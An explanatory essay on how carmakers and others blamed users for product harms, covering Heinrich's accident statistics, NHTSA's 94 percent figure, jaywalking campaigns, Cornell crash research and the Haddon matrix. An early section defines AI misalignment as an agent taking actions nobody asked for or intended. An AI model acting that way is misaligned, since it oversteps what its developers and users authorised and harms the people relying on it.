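# Industries that framed product dangers as user misconduct, and what the record says about AI

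## What it means to blame the user, and how to test the claim

A user-misconduct framing attributes a product's harm mainly to misconduct by its users, including criminals. Carmakers have blamed drivers, gun companies have blamed criminals, and opioid makers have blamed addicts. Software firms have pointed to careless customers, and social media companies to bad actors on their platforms. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now warn that people may misuse their models, but an AI system can also do damage that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

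Blaming the user is sometimes right. Drunk driving is the usual example of a harm that fell when governments and campaigners targeted the conduct. Such blame is hard to assess because the people who make it tend to make three claims at once: that users cause the harm, that changing users is the best remedy, and that the maker doesn't owe anyone money, a warning or a safer product. Evidence for one claim does not settle the other two.

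### Three claims that can come apart

*Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (Heinrich, 1929) describes a worker who takes the guard off the gears of his lathe, against instructions, and gets hurt. Herbert William Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company, insisted that the cause "must be recorded as disregard of instruction". Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that more instruction is the best remedy. A switch that stops the lathe whenever the guard is off might prevent many more injuries, and the employer or the lathe's manufacturer might be responsible for providing it.

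Whether users are at fault, whether changing their behavior is the best remedy, and what the maker owes them are separate questions. If a factory wires a batch of heaters badly, the buyers have done nothing wrong, yet for the first week the quickest way to prevent fires is to tell them to unplug the heaters. A drain cleaner may be safe for anyone who follows clear instructions, so that changing what users do is the best remedy, but the maker still owes them those instructions. A maker may arguably owe nothing for a danger that nobody could have known about at the time of sale, even though no user misbehaved and no change of habits would have helped.

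Under product liability law, which decides when makers must pay for injuries from their goods, a maker may have to design or warn against foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that it could expect. A toddler who eats pills from a bottle is not using them as the manufacturer intended, but any manufacturer knows that toddlers do this. A maker's claim that the user misused its product can therefore be true and still be a poor defence.

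### Whose misconduct it is

The word "user" covers people in very different positions. A driver who speeds into a tree hurts himself, so he has some reason to listen to a warning, and a stronger car protects him even if he ignores it. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper commits a crime against someone who did not choose the risk, and safety advice won't stop him. Preventing such crimes requires policing and punishment, control over who may buy the product, or changes to the product that make the crime harder.

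A hacker who breaks in through a flaw in a program is an outsider, and the customer is the victim. The software company may still blame the customer for a weak password or a missed update.

Then there is the case in which the product does harm without anyone's misconduct, as when the brakes fail on a car that its owner drives well and services on time. No campaign aimed at drivers could prevent that crash. (Real cases mix these types, of course. A drunk driver can kill himself and a pedestrian in the same minute.)

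In AI, misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam emails. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. Like failed brakes, it is a product failure. But a failed brake stops working, whereas an AI agent, which uses tools to take a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step, can go on to do things that nobody asked for. Researchers dispute whether AI risk divides cleanly into misuse and accident, but the terms misuse and misalignment at least separate cases in which somebody meant harm from cases in which nobody did.

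*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) offers some rough evidence on how often each kind occurs. It sorts a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms, by how the harm came about. AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, played a part in 89 of them. Misuse was harder to count because in 48 incidents Hoffmann could not tell whether a user had abused an ordinary system or a developer had built the system for harm.

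The database depends on journalists, so it over-represents whatever catches their attention, and Hoffmann assumed that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Most of the failures are also far from misalignment. For example, when face recognition software matches the wrong man and the police arrest him, the software has made an error but has not acted on its own. Still, a developer who talked only about misuse would leave out the most common type of case in the sample.

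### Why a share of causes does not pick the remedy

A behavioural remedy is meant to change what people do, through education, warnings, policing or punishment. A design remedy changes the product or its default settings so that the same conduct does less harm. Neither kind is inherently better, because people ignore warnings and a design change can drive users to something more dangerous.

People who favour behavioural remedies usually cite a percentage to argue that most of the harm involves user error, so the effort should go into changing users' behaviour. Two famous figures have been used this way, one from factories and one from roads.

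The factory figure comes from Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to people's unsafe acts, 10 percent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2 percent to unpreventable causes. The workplace is a close parallel to the consumer case, with the employer in roughly the maker's position. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* (2021), a compendium chapter, dates the rise of behavioural theories of accidents to the figure's publication, after two decades in which engineers had run the safety movement and concentrated on the working environment.

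Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, examined how Heinrich got the number. Heinrich took 12,000 cases from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from the records of plant owners. He charged each accident either to a person or to a machine, writing that "in no case were both personal and mechanical causes charged". That rule matters more than the size of the sample. In the lathe case, the insurance codes of the day would have recorded an accident with gears, and Heinrich would have recorded disobedience. Both entries are accurate, but if the clerk may make only one, the final percentage depends heavily on which he prefers.

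Analysts who allowed more than one cause per accident got very different results. Manuele cites a study of 91,773 injury cases in Pennsylvania in 1953, which found hazardous mechanical or physical conditions in 92 percent of nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 percent. At least 85 percent of the injuries must therefore have involved both, so a factory owner or trade union could accurately quote one figure while leaving out the other cause.

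Researchers still dispute how much of Heinrich's claim holds up. Manuele could not find the original data and doubts that insurance files held usable information on causes. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, points out that without the data nobody has been able to verify or refute the 88 percent figure. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, argues that modern critics make claims about Heinrich that a proper reading of his work does not support. Manuele counters Heinrich with a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 percent of problems lie in the system and 15 percent with the worker, but this split has the same problem as Heinrich's because it depends on who assigns the causes.

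Heinrich, who produced the most influential figure for blaming workers, believed that workers caused most accidents but that employers were responsible for preventing them. In his eighth axiom, quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he wrote that management has the best opportunity and ability to prevent accidents "and therefore should assume the responsibility".

The road figure comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its investigators went to the scene of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally named one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) attributes the critical reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in about 2 percent, and to the environment,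 such as slick roads, in another 2 percent.

The critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain, and NHTSA wrote that it "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault to driver, vehicle or environment. The 2 percent figure for vehicles is also less reliable than it looks, because investigators checked the vehicles only by eye and from the outside, which made worn tires easier to detect than hidden faults.

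Few people who cite the 94 percent figure mention its caveat. Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020) complains that organisations kept citing human error as the cause of crashes, and that the habit started with the US Transportation Secretary. One Maine resident sent NHTSA's summary to the state legislature with a note that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent. He was arguing that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety, but the survey cannot show that because it did not include detailed vehicle inspections.

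Even if the 94 percent figure were beyond dispute and held for deaths as well as crashes, it would not be enough to decide where to spend the money. Suppose that 1,000 people die in crashes each year in an invented country, and that 940 of the deaths involve a driver's error and would not have happened without it. A publicity campaign that removes 2 percent of those errors would save about 19 lives (2 percent of 940). A new car design that halves the chance of dying in a crash would save 500 lives if every car had it, because it protects people in all 1,000 cases, whoever made the mistake.

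The second calculation doesn't use the 94 percent figure. The figure hardly affects the first one either, because if drivers were at fault in every crash, the campaign would save 20 people instead of 19.

The result reverses if a seriously enforced law removes 40 percent of the errors and the best available change to the car cuts the chance of dying by 5 percent. The law then saves 376 lives and the change to the car saves 50. The behavioural remedy would still save more lives, 200 to 50, if driver error played a part in only half of the deaths.

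A campaign or law aimed at user behaviour saves more lives than a design change when *s* × *e* is greater than *d*, where *s* is the share of deaths that depend on user error, *e* is the fraction of those errors that the campaign or law removes, and *d* is the fraction of all deaths that the design change prevents. If *s* is 0.94 and a redesigned car would halve deaths, a campaign would have to eliminate more than 53 percent of driver errors to save more lives. The share *s* also limits how many lives a campaign can save. If error played a part in only 5 percent of deaths, even a perfect campaign could prevent no more than 50 in every 1,000.

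This comparison leaves out cost, which can reverse the ranking again, and a country can use both remedies instead of choosing one. In the first example, the campaign and the new car together save about 509 lives.

It also wrongly assumes that only persuasion or punishment can reduce errors. Among the drivers to whom NHTSA assigned a critical reason, 41 percent had made a recognition error, such as inattention or distraction. Automatic braking is a design remedy aimed at this kind of error, since it acts when the driver fails to look up. The Haddon matrix, a grid that sorts countermeasures by whether they act before, during or after a crash, makes such options easier to consider.

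### Four questions for each case

A claim that users are to blame can be tested by breaking it into questions that records, trials or comparisons can answer. These four questions apply to cars and guns as well as to AI models.

1. How much of the harm passes through user conduct? The count should allow several causes per case, as the Pennsylvania study did, and it should say whether the user hurt himself, attacked somebody else, or was the victim of an outsider.

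2. Which remedy reduced the harm in fact? This calls for deaths or injuries before and after a measure, preferably next to a place that did not adopt it, since harm can fall for unrelated reasons.

3. Who promoted the framing? A company that would have to pay for a redesign has an obvious interest in the answer, and so may its critics. An interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for evidence that the interested party did not produce or pay for.

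4. Who was able to prevent the harm? This depends on who knew about the danger, who controlled the product or the conduct, and what it would have cost them to act. A maker that knows how customers misuse its product and can fix it cheaply is in a different position from one that learns of the danger from the newspapers.

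## Cars from the 1920s to 1965: blaming the driver

When cars first crowded into American cities, most people blamed the driver for any collision, and the motor industry objected. Walkers, pushcart sellers and children at play had long shared the street, so a motorist who hit one of them looked like an intruder. In *Street Rivals*, a history of how that view changed, Norton (2007) estimates that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. A safety expert said in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt.

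### How walking in the street became an offence

Many city people wanted to make cars safer by changing their design. In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. When the magazine American City surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them. But a car held to 25 miles per hour would lose much of its appeal to buyers, so local motor interests paid for a large campaign against the ordinance, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. According to Norton, car makers, dealers and motor clubs learned from the scare that they had to change what people thought streets were for.

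Motor interests blamed pedestrians partly through an insult, "jaywalker." A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* says the car industry invented the term, but Peter Norton found it in newspapers from 1909 and describes it as an obscure Midwestern expression that motor interests took up and redefined. Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a digest of articles about his work, dates the first arrests of jaywalkers to Kansas City in 1912. Enforcement there went badly, and a local safety expert reported in 1920 that women had used their parasols on policemen who tried to keep them out of the roadway.

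Ridicule worked better than arrests. During the "safety weeks" that cities held in the early 1920s, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and a New York parade featured a clown being repeatedly bumped from behind by a slow Model T. In Los Angeles, a traffic commission headed by Studebaker's top regional salesman hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a new ordinance. It took effect in January 1925 and included fines for jaywalkers. The Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcement until the rules had been publicised, and at first the police mostly relied on whistles and bystanders' laughter to deter offenders. Motor interests then promoted the Los Angeles code to cities across the country.

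The industry also produced accident statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, sent newspapers blank accident report forms, used the completed forms to assign blame, and sent back the results for publication. George Graham, the car manufacturer who proposed the service, announced before any forms had come back that "in a majority of automobile accidents" the pedestrian was at fault. As with Heinrich's 88 percent, the figure depended on who assigned the causes. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected the industry was behind it. Norton shows that the timing fits, but this does not prove that the news service changed the coverage, since city safety campaigns were spreading the same message.

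Car makers were warier of the slogan "Safety First". Yoshida's *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire* reports Norton's account that the Chicago and Northwestern Railway coined it in 1910 to draw attention away from the rail industry's poor safety record. The slogan suited any company that wanted workers or pedestrians to take more care, but critics could just as easily use it to ask whether motorists were the real danger. According to Norton, car makers backed away from it in the 1920s and said explicitly that it was "too dangerous for us".

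### The nut behind the wheel

Motor interests were willing to mock bad drivers because the worst of them might provoke rules that restricted all drivers. In 1922 the American Automobile Association (AAA), the national federation of motor clubs, offered $25 for the best insult for a reckless motorist; the winning entry, "flivverboob", never caught on.

A joke from the 1920s blamed the driver. *The most dangerous part of an automobile*, a collection of dated newspaper quotations, begins with a verse from the Brooklyn Standard Union of December 10, 1922, which lists the troublesome things about a car and ends with "the nut behind the wheel". In 1929 a speaker at an industrial safety school in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, called the automobile "an innocent enough machine" and blamed the nut behind the wheel. Columnists, letter writers and a doctor repeated the line through the 1950s, and New York's traffic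 commissioner, Henry Barnes, was still using it in 1966.

A 2003 book attributes the saying to the National Safety Council, but none of the earlier quotations in the collection comes from the Council or a car company. The saying looks like a newspaper joke that safety speakers borrowed, and nobody has shown that the industry planted it.

The joke is only about what causes a crash. Once the car hits something, the steering column may crush the driver's chest, or a door may fly open and throw him onto the road. Few official safety programmes before the 1960s paid much attention to those injuries.

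### Why engineering meant roads

In May 1946 President Harry Truman told some 2,000 delegates at a highway safety conference in Washington that "enforcement, engineering, and education" could make their communities safe. Of these three Es, enforcement covered traffic laws, police and courts, and education covered school lessons, driver training and publicity. Engineering mostly meant road design. *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, Weingroff's 2003 history for the Federal Highway Administration, summarises the conference's Action Program, which included proposals for better accident records, uniform traffic rules, stricter licensing and safer highways. The program's main headings did not include car design.

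One reason was that state and local governments built the roads, licensed the drivers and ran the police, so those were the things their officials could improve. No public agency was responsible for how cars were built, and according to Weingroff, people at the time generally accepted that the industry should set its own rules.

The programmes' goal of preventing accidents also mattered, because a padded dashboard can only reduce injuries once an accident happens. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for NHTSA, found that General Motors (GM) too defined safety as accident prevention and assigned it to those responsible for driver education, law enforcement and road building.

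This definition also suited car companies. Taxpayers would pay for better roads, which would make driving more attractive, whereas a manufacturer would have to pay for a better car and explain to customers why they needed it. The companies' interest does not make the case for roads wrong, and engineers did consider cars. A 1956 short film, *Engineering for Traffic Safety*, listed vehicles as a concern of traffic engineers, after streets and traffic operations.

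Education had the weakest evidence of the three. Old Cars Weekly's *Keep your hands at 10 and 2* reports that Amos Neyhart, a Penn State professor who started the first high school driving course in 1933, said after 35 years that trained drivers had 50 to 60 percent fewer accidents than others. But he was judging his own work, and teenagers who take a driving course may be more careful to begin with. A fair test would assign students to the course at random.

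### Who paid for the message

Industrialists founded the National Safety Council in 1913 on the theory that all kinds of accidents were preventable. Congress gave it a federal charter in 1953, which brought prestige, but it remained privately financed. Its magazine, Public Safety, reported on new safety features in cars and then told readers that the complete solution "rests with the individual", meaning the driver or the pedestrian.

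The President's Action Committee for Traffic Safety had closer ties to the car makers. President Dwight Eisenhower set it up in April 1954. Its chairman, Harlow Curtice, was president of GM, the largest car company, and raised the private money that paid the staff director's salary and expenses. The secretary, Light Yost, also came from GM, and the volunteer director, Rear Admiral Harold Miller, worked for the American Petroleum Institute. Because the committee bore the President's name, the public could easily take its work for government policy.

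Motor interests also paid for safety lessons in schools and films in cinemas. According to Norton, AAA was the leading provider of classroom safety lessons by the late 1920s. In 1956 the President's committee made eight films with the industry-funded Automotive Safety Foundation and the foundation of Alfred P. Sloan, GM's honorary chairman. Seven of the eight dealt with matters such as traffic courts, police and accident records.

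The committee was more than a front. It also included trade union leaders, a farmers' representative and the governor of Colorado. Eisenhower, who was shocked that cars had killed more Americans than all the country's wars, seems to have believed in it. But the only member with a professional reason to ask whether the cars themselves could be safer was the man whose company would have had to change them.

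### Two Safe Driving Days

In its best-known project, the committee asked the country to go a day without a traffic accident. Governors issued proclamations, Eisenhower filmed an appeal, and ten days of publicity led up to the first Safe Driving Day on December 15, 1954. That day 51 people died on the roads, compared with 60 on the matching Wednesday in 1953. Injuries fell from 1,807 to 966.

Public Safety wrote that a 17.5 percent reduction in deaths, kept up all year, would have saved more than 6,000 lives. Nine fewer deaths out of 60 is actually a 15 percent reduction, but the larger problem is that daily road deaths vary a good deal by chance. If they average 60, a day with 52 or 68 is not unusual. Deaths had also been running below the previous year's level for most of 1954, before anyone had heard of the campaign. The drop in injuries is too large to explain the same way, but the two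 days may have differed in weather or in how carefully the police counted.

The second Safe Driving Day was held on December 1, 1955, two months after Eisenhower's heart attack, and he could not lead it in person. The death toll was 89, compared with 81 on the comparable day of 1954. Over both years, 140 people died on Safe Driving Days and 141 on the comparison days.

The Council's statistician found fewer deaths than a year earlier across the 21 days around the second event, but deaths for December as a whole were 12 percent higher than the December before. The committee dropped the idea. The Federal Highway Administration's *Maintaining the Focus* (2024), a chapter of Weingroff's history, reprints a later interview in which J. W. Bethea, the committee's staff director, called the day a "gimmick".

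### Did safety sell?

Ford tried something different in the autumn of 1955 by making safety a selling point. Its engineers had been crashing cars since the early 1950s, and Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, took up their proposals for the 1956 models. Every Ford came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly on impact and a mirror less likely to shed broken glass. Buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. The company raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to almost $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

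GM argued against seat belts. Its engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, said a belt could cause serious injury by fixing the point where the body folds in a crash. The evidence for this was weak. An industry committee chaired by Howard Gandelot, GM's safety engineer, cited tests at Ohio State University in which researchers dropped a cage containing drugged dogs held by window-washers' belts across their stomachs. But Cornell University researchers, who had studied real air crashes for years, found that injuries from belts were practically non-existent.

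The committee's draft report also described belts as "not essential for safe driving". That was true, but belts were meant to protect people in a crash. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the industry never published the report.

GM had reason to worry about the quality of seat belts. When Consumers Union, a consumer group, tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts offered as options on GM's own Chevrolets and Pontiacs. A common standard was the sensible response, but the car makers' trade association, which GM dominated, had opposed a proposal for the American Standards Association to write one. The trade association said this would duplicate work by the Society of Automotive Engineers, which published recommendations in November 1955.

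A commercial objection lay behind the technical ones, much like the fear that had put car makers off "Safety First". GM believed that any talk of crashes spoiled the pleasure of driving and so hurt every car maker's sales. Ralph Nader, later the industry's best-known critic, wrote that GM executives pressed Ford's management to stop. Whatever the reason, Ford ordered a change of theme in January 1956, and by late summer its advertisements did not mention safety.

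The industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. As the saying went, "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars". Robert Lacey's 1986 history of Ford, which Weingroff quotes, calls the campaign a disaster and reports that Chevrolet widened its sales lead that year by nearly 300 percent. The market shares that Ronan collected make this look much less dramatic.

| Share of US new car market | 1955 | 1956 |
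|---|---|---|
| Ford (the make) | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Chevrolet | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Ford Motor Company, all makes | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| General Motors, all makes | 50.8% | 50.8% |

Chevrolet's lead over Ford grew from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points, an increase of about 250 percent, but the percentage is large only because the original lead was tiny. Ford's own share also rose. Its sales fell, but the whole industry sold far fewer cars that year than in 1955. Chevrolet had also restyled its car, while Ford had hardly changed the body of its own. Some Ford officials believed that the safety theme had saved them from a worse year.

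However, Ford Motor Company's market share was around 27 percent in early 1956, while the safety campaign was still running, and it ended the year higher, after the advertising had changed. The increase was small, and too much else was happening in the market to credit it to the new advertisements.

Orders for the optional equipment are a more direct test. According to Ford, 45 percent of buyers in the first year ordered the padding, compared with 25 percent who had ordered automatic transmission when that was new. The comparison favors the padding, which cost only $16. Ronan gives two figures for seat belts, one buyer in seven and 11.2 percent. McNamara told a congressional hearing that demand had far exceeded expectations and that Ford could not get the 1,000 buckles a day it needed. In a Ford survey, 14 percent of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car.

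Seat belts sold about as well as a good optional extra. Ford's campaign probably didn't lose it customers, but more than 85 percent of them bought cars without belts, and across the industry only 5 to 7 percent of buyers chose them. Earlier, in 1949, Nash had put belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later it reported that only 1,000 had been used. Since so few customers asked for belts, makers would have had to fit them as standard to get them into most cars, at a cost that Ronan puts at about $5 a belt.

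Ford's retreat led to unnecessary deaths, but surely fewer than the 200,000 over ten years that Ronan concludes. Ronan multiplies by ten Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, which assumes that all the old cars on the road could have had belts at once and that everyone would have worn them.

### The case for the industry's view

Drivers did make deadly mistakes. The National Safety Council studied 501 fatal accidents from the Christmas weekend of 1955 and listed excessive speed, drinking, darkness and pedestrian errors as the main factors. Licensing was often a formality. Truman complained that in his home state of Missouri anyone could buy a licence for 25 cents at the corner drugstore.

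The roads were also dangerous, and improving them made driving safer. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1955 that modern highways with controlled access had a quarter to half the death rate of older roads. Dividing a highway is a design remedy because it keeps drivers who drift across the line from hitting oncoming traffic. But it was a mistake to treat better roads as a reason not to make cars safer.

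The industry's best evidence was the long fall in the death rate. In 1937 there were 14.7 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, and by 1956 there were 6.4. At the 1937 rate, about 92,600 people would have died in 1956, instead of roughly 40,000. Supporters of the three Es could fairly say that driving had become much safer without any federal law on car design.

But the death rate per mile doesn't show why it fell. Truman credited his 1946 conference with saving at least 6,500 lives that year because the rate had dropped from 12 in 1941 to 9.8, but it had been falling before the war too. Better roads, better brakes and more practised drivers could all have contributed, and nobody had set up a comparison to separate their effects. The improvement had also stalled by the mid-1950s, with a rate of 6.3 in 1954 and 6.4 in each of the next two years. About 39,600 people were killed in 1956, almost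 exactly as many as in 1937, because Americans were driving so much more. The toll was approaching 50,000 a year by 1966, when Congress passed the first federal law on car safety.

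## Injury data and the first federal car safety law, 1942 to 1975

Vehicle failures accounted for only 14 percent of accidents on the Pennsylvania Turnpike in its first 13 years. *Design Factors in Automotive Safety* (1956), a paper for car engineers, cites this figure as an example of how much safety the industry had built into its cars. The figure may well be right, but it covers only what started each accident. Since 1942, a small group of researchers in New York had been studying what injured the people inside the cars.

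### People who survived long falls

Hugh DeHaven was an inventor with no advanced degree. While training as a pilot in Texas in 1917, he collided with another plane, spun down from 500 feet and survived with two broken legs and a ruptured pancreas. Other pilots called his survival luck. According to Nader's *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, DeHaven thought physics could explain it, and he began to connect pilots' head injuries with the hard structures in their cockpits.

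In 1942 DeHaven published a study of eight people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. One worker fell from a smokestack onto loose rubble, hit the ground with a force DeHaven estimated at just under 25,000 pounds, and returned to work after a day in hospital. According to Scroll.in, a woman who fell from a seventh-floor window went through a pine-board roof, landing on her head at 40 miles per hour. She survived with a broken bone in her neck, and DeHaven noticed that the roof was more damaged than she was.

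His explanation was stopping distance. If a body moving at speed *v* comes to rest at a steady rate over a distance *d*, its deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, so doubling the distance halves the force. A head that hits something solid at 15 miles per hour and stops within a quarter of an inch decelerates at about 360 g, or 360 times the acceleration of gravity. At 50 miles per hour, against a surface that dents by five inches, it decelerates at about 200 g. Slipping on ice can therefore be worse for the head than a much faster crash into something that gives way.

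DeHaven concluded that the body could briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force came across it rather than along its length. A padded dashboard might save someone who would die hitting a sharp-edged one.

Because DeHaven picked only people who had lived, his cases can't show the odds of surviving a long fall. *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall* (Snyder, 1963) covers 137 survivors, some of whom fell as far as 275 feet, but it also leaves out people who died. That omission matters less for DeHaven's main point, that the surface a person hits can decide how badly they are hurt. To learn how often car parts injured people, researchers needed records of thousands of ordinary crashes.

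### Cornell's crash reports

Cornell University Medical College in New York gave DeHaven a research post in March 1942, and he directed its crash injury project until 1954. The project began with aircraft. Its later car branch, Automotive Crash Injury Research, relied on police and doctors in a dozen or more states.

*How To Cut the Highway Toll in Half*, a 1960 plea for better car design by the statistician Bross, describes how a case entered Cornell's main sample. An accident qualified if it happened in a designated rural area, state troopers investigated it, and someone in the car was hurt. The trooper wrote down the speed, the type of collision and where each person sat, and photographed the car. The doctor who treated the injured filled in a medical form. Cornell's staff then checked the reports for errors and put the information on punch cards.

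Nader later contrasted this work, which he said ran on a tiny government budget, with the "do-nothingness" of the car companies. That is unfair to some of them. *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities*, a 1958 Cornell study by Tourin, lists Ford and Chrysler among its funders, along with the Army and the National Institutes of Health, but not GM.

Tourin examined the common belief that being "thrown clear" of a crash saved lives. He had reports on 3,261 cars and their 7,337 occupants, 13.6 percent of whom were thrown completely out through a door. Of those thrown out, 12.1 percent died, compared with 2.5 percent of those who stayed inside.

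The raw comparison exaggerates the danger of ejection, because violent crashes are more likely both to throw people out and to kill them whether or not they are ejected. Tourin therefore sorted the cases by seat and by five grades of accident severity. In moderately severe accidents, 6 of the 578 right front passengers who stayed inside died, as did 14 of the 115 who were ejected. If the ejected passengers had died at the same rate as those who stayed inside, about 1 of them would have died.

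Across all the groups, he estimated that 53 of the ejected occupants would have died if they had stayed inside, but 121 did. Keeping them in would therefore have prevented 68 of the 268 deaths in the sample, or 25 percent. (The unadjusted rates would have given about 96 preventable deaths.) Allowing for milder accidents in cities, he estimated that 5,500 lives a year could be saved nationwide.

The adjustment depended on the severity grades, and within one grade the people thrown out of their cars may still have been in worse crashes than those who stayed inside. The sample also left out every accident in which nobody was hurt, so neither death rate applies to collisions in general.

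Cornell could also check whether a change to the car had worked. Most American cars from the 1956 model year on had modified door locks, with a metal stop to keep the latch from slipping out when the frame twisted. In rollovers, 14.1 percent of people ejected through doors died, compared with 0.8 percent of those who stayed inside. Bross was disappointed that the new locks held only about 25 percent better than the old ones in these crashes. He suspected that the fashion for hardtops, which had weaker roof supports, had cancelled out part of the gain.

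*Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* (Garrett, 1962) reported the fuller test, which covered 14,135 cars. Under comparable accident conditions, doors opened 33 percent less often in the newer cars, complete ejections fell by 40 percent, and dangerous or fatal injuries fell by 12 percent. Garrett estimated that the new locks would save about 1,800 lives a year once every car had them, roughly a third of the number that perfect locks could save.

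Bross did not deny that drivers caused accidents, but he thought their behavior had little influence once the accident had started, when "psychology leaves off, and physics and biology take over". He compared blaming the driver with the old belief that plague was a punishment for sin. He also wanted every new car to have a sealed governor set at 70 miles per hour, a less restrictive version of the device that Cincinnati voters had rejected in the 1920s.

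*A Review of ACIR Findings* (1964) covers ten years of Cornell data from 28 states and lists ejection, the steering wheel, the instrument panel and the windshield as the leading sources of injury. The steering column was a rigid pole ending in a narrow hub. A frontal crash could drive it back toward the driver at high speed (Kahane, *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, 1981).

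In the 1960s, manufacturers and safety researchers responded with steering columns that collapse at a controlled rate under the driver's chest, an application of DeHaven's work on stopping distance. Federal standards required them in all new cars from January 1968. Kahane estimated that they would prevent 1,300 deaths and 23,000 injuries serious enough to need hospital treatment each year once all cars complied, and that they added $10 to the lifetime cost of a car. If Americans buy ten million new cars a year, that comes to about $77,000 for each death prevented, before counting the injuries. Kahane, who worked for the agency that had issued the rule, also reported that the columns cushioned drivers less well when the blow came at an angle.

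### Haddon's energy and his matrix

William Haddon, a physician trained in public health, gave this work a general theory. To control malaria, doctors identify the parasite and look for any point at which they can stop it from reaching people, rather than focusing only on patients who forget their mosquito nets. Haddon argued in the 1960s that the parasite's equivalent in injuries is energy. Injury occurs when energy from motion, heat or electricity reaches the body in larger amounts, or faster, than its tissues can bear. In this scheme, a car resembles the mosquito because it carries the harmful agent to the person. Queensland Health, an Australian health department, applies the scheme to falls among older people and likewise defines the agent as energy that reaches someone through a vehicle or object.

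A car at 50 miles per hour has four times the kinetic energy it has at 25. An engineer can reduce that energy, keep it away from people, or spread it over more time and more of the body, regardless of who was at fault.

In 1972 Haddon published a grid that set out the options. Its rows are the periods before, during and after the event, and its columns are the person, the product and the surroundings. Suppose a tired man is driving home at night in a 1955 sedan. He drifts onto a soft shoulder, the car rolls over, his door springs open and he lands on the road. Nobody finds him for half an hour. Each cell below lists something that might have changed the outcome.

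| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | He sleeps before the trip, or drives more slowly | A governor limits the speed; good tires grip the shoulder | A firm, wide shoulder gives him room to recover |
| During | He wears a seat belt, if the car has one | The latch holds; the roof keeps its shape; padding covers hard edges | The roadside is flat and has no ditch |
| After | He is fit enough to survive until help comes | The fuel tank doesn't leak; rescuers can open the doors | There is a telephone nearby, and a trained ambulance crew |

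In Haddon's matrix, a trooper's entry of "fell asleep" would concern only the top left cell, which covers the driver before the crash. The "three Es" of the 1946 conference covered most of the top row, except for the car, but did little about the middle cell, which covers the car during the crash and includes the door latch.

The grid lists options without ranking them by cost or effectiveness, and it gives no reason to neglect the driver. A safety official using it would still need figures like Cornell's to decide which cell to spend money on.

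### From a magazine article to the 1966 Act

Daniel Patrick Moynihan helped bring the findings to the public with his article "Epidemic on the Highways", published in the political magazine The Reporter in April 1959. According to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), Moynihan stressed that people already knew how to make vehicles safer. Nader, then a young lawyer, published a similar article in The Nation the same month. In 1964 Moynihan, who was by then at the Labor Department, hired him as a part-time consultant at $50 a day.

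In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Nader distinguished the first collision, when the car hits something, from the second, when the occupants hit the inside of the car. He also attacked the President's traffic safety committee and the National Safety Council as industry-financed groups that kept attention on drivers.

The best-known part of the book claims that GM's Chevrolet Corvair could lose its grip at the rear and roll over. This claim about the cause of crashes has held up less well than the rest of the book. After testing the early Corvair, NHTSA concluded in 1972 that it was no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars of its time.

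Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose subcommittee had been holding hearings on traffic safety since March 1965, called Nader to testify on February 10, 1966. "A civilized society should want to protect even the nut behind the wheel," Nader said, along with the innocent people who get in his way. He told Senator Robert Kennedy that even people who were drunk or looking out of the window should have a crashworthy car as a second line of defence. Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, whatever the cause. Nader thought it should come first because the car was easier to control than the driver and changes to it would last.

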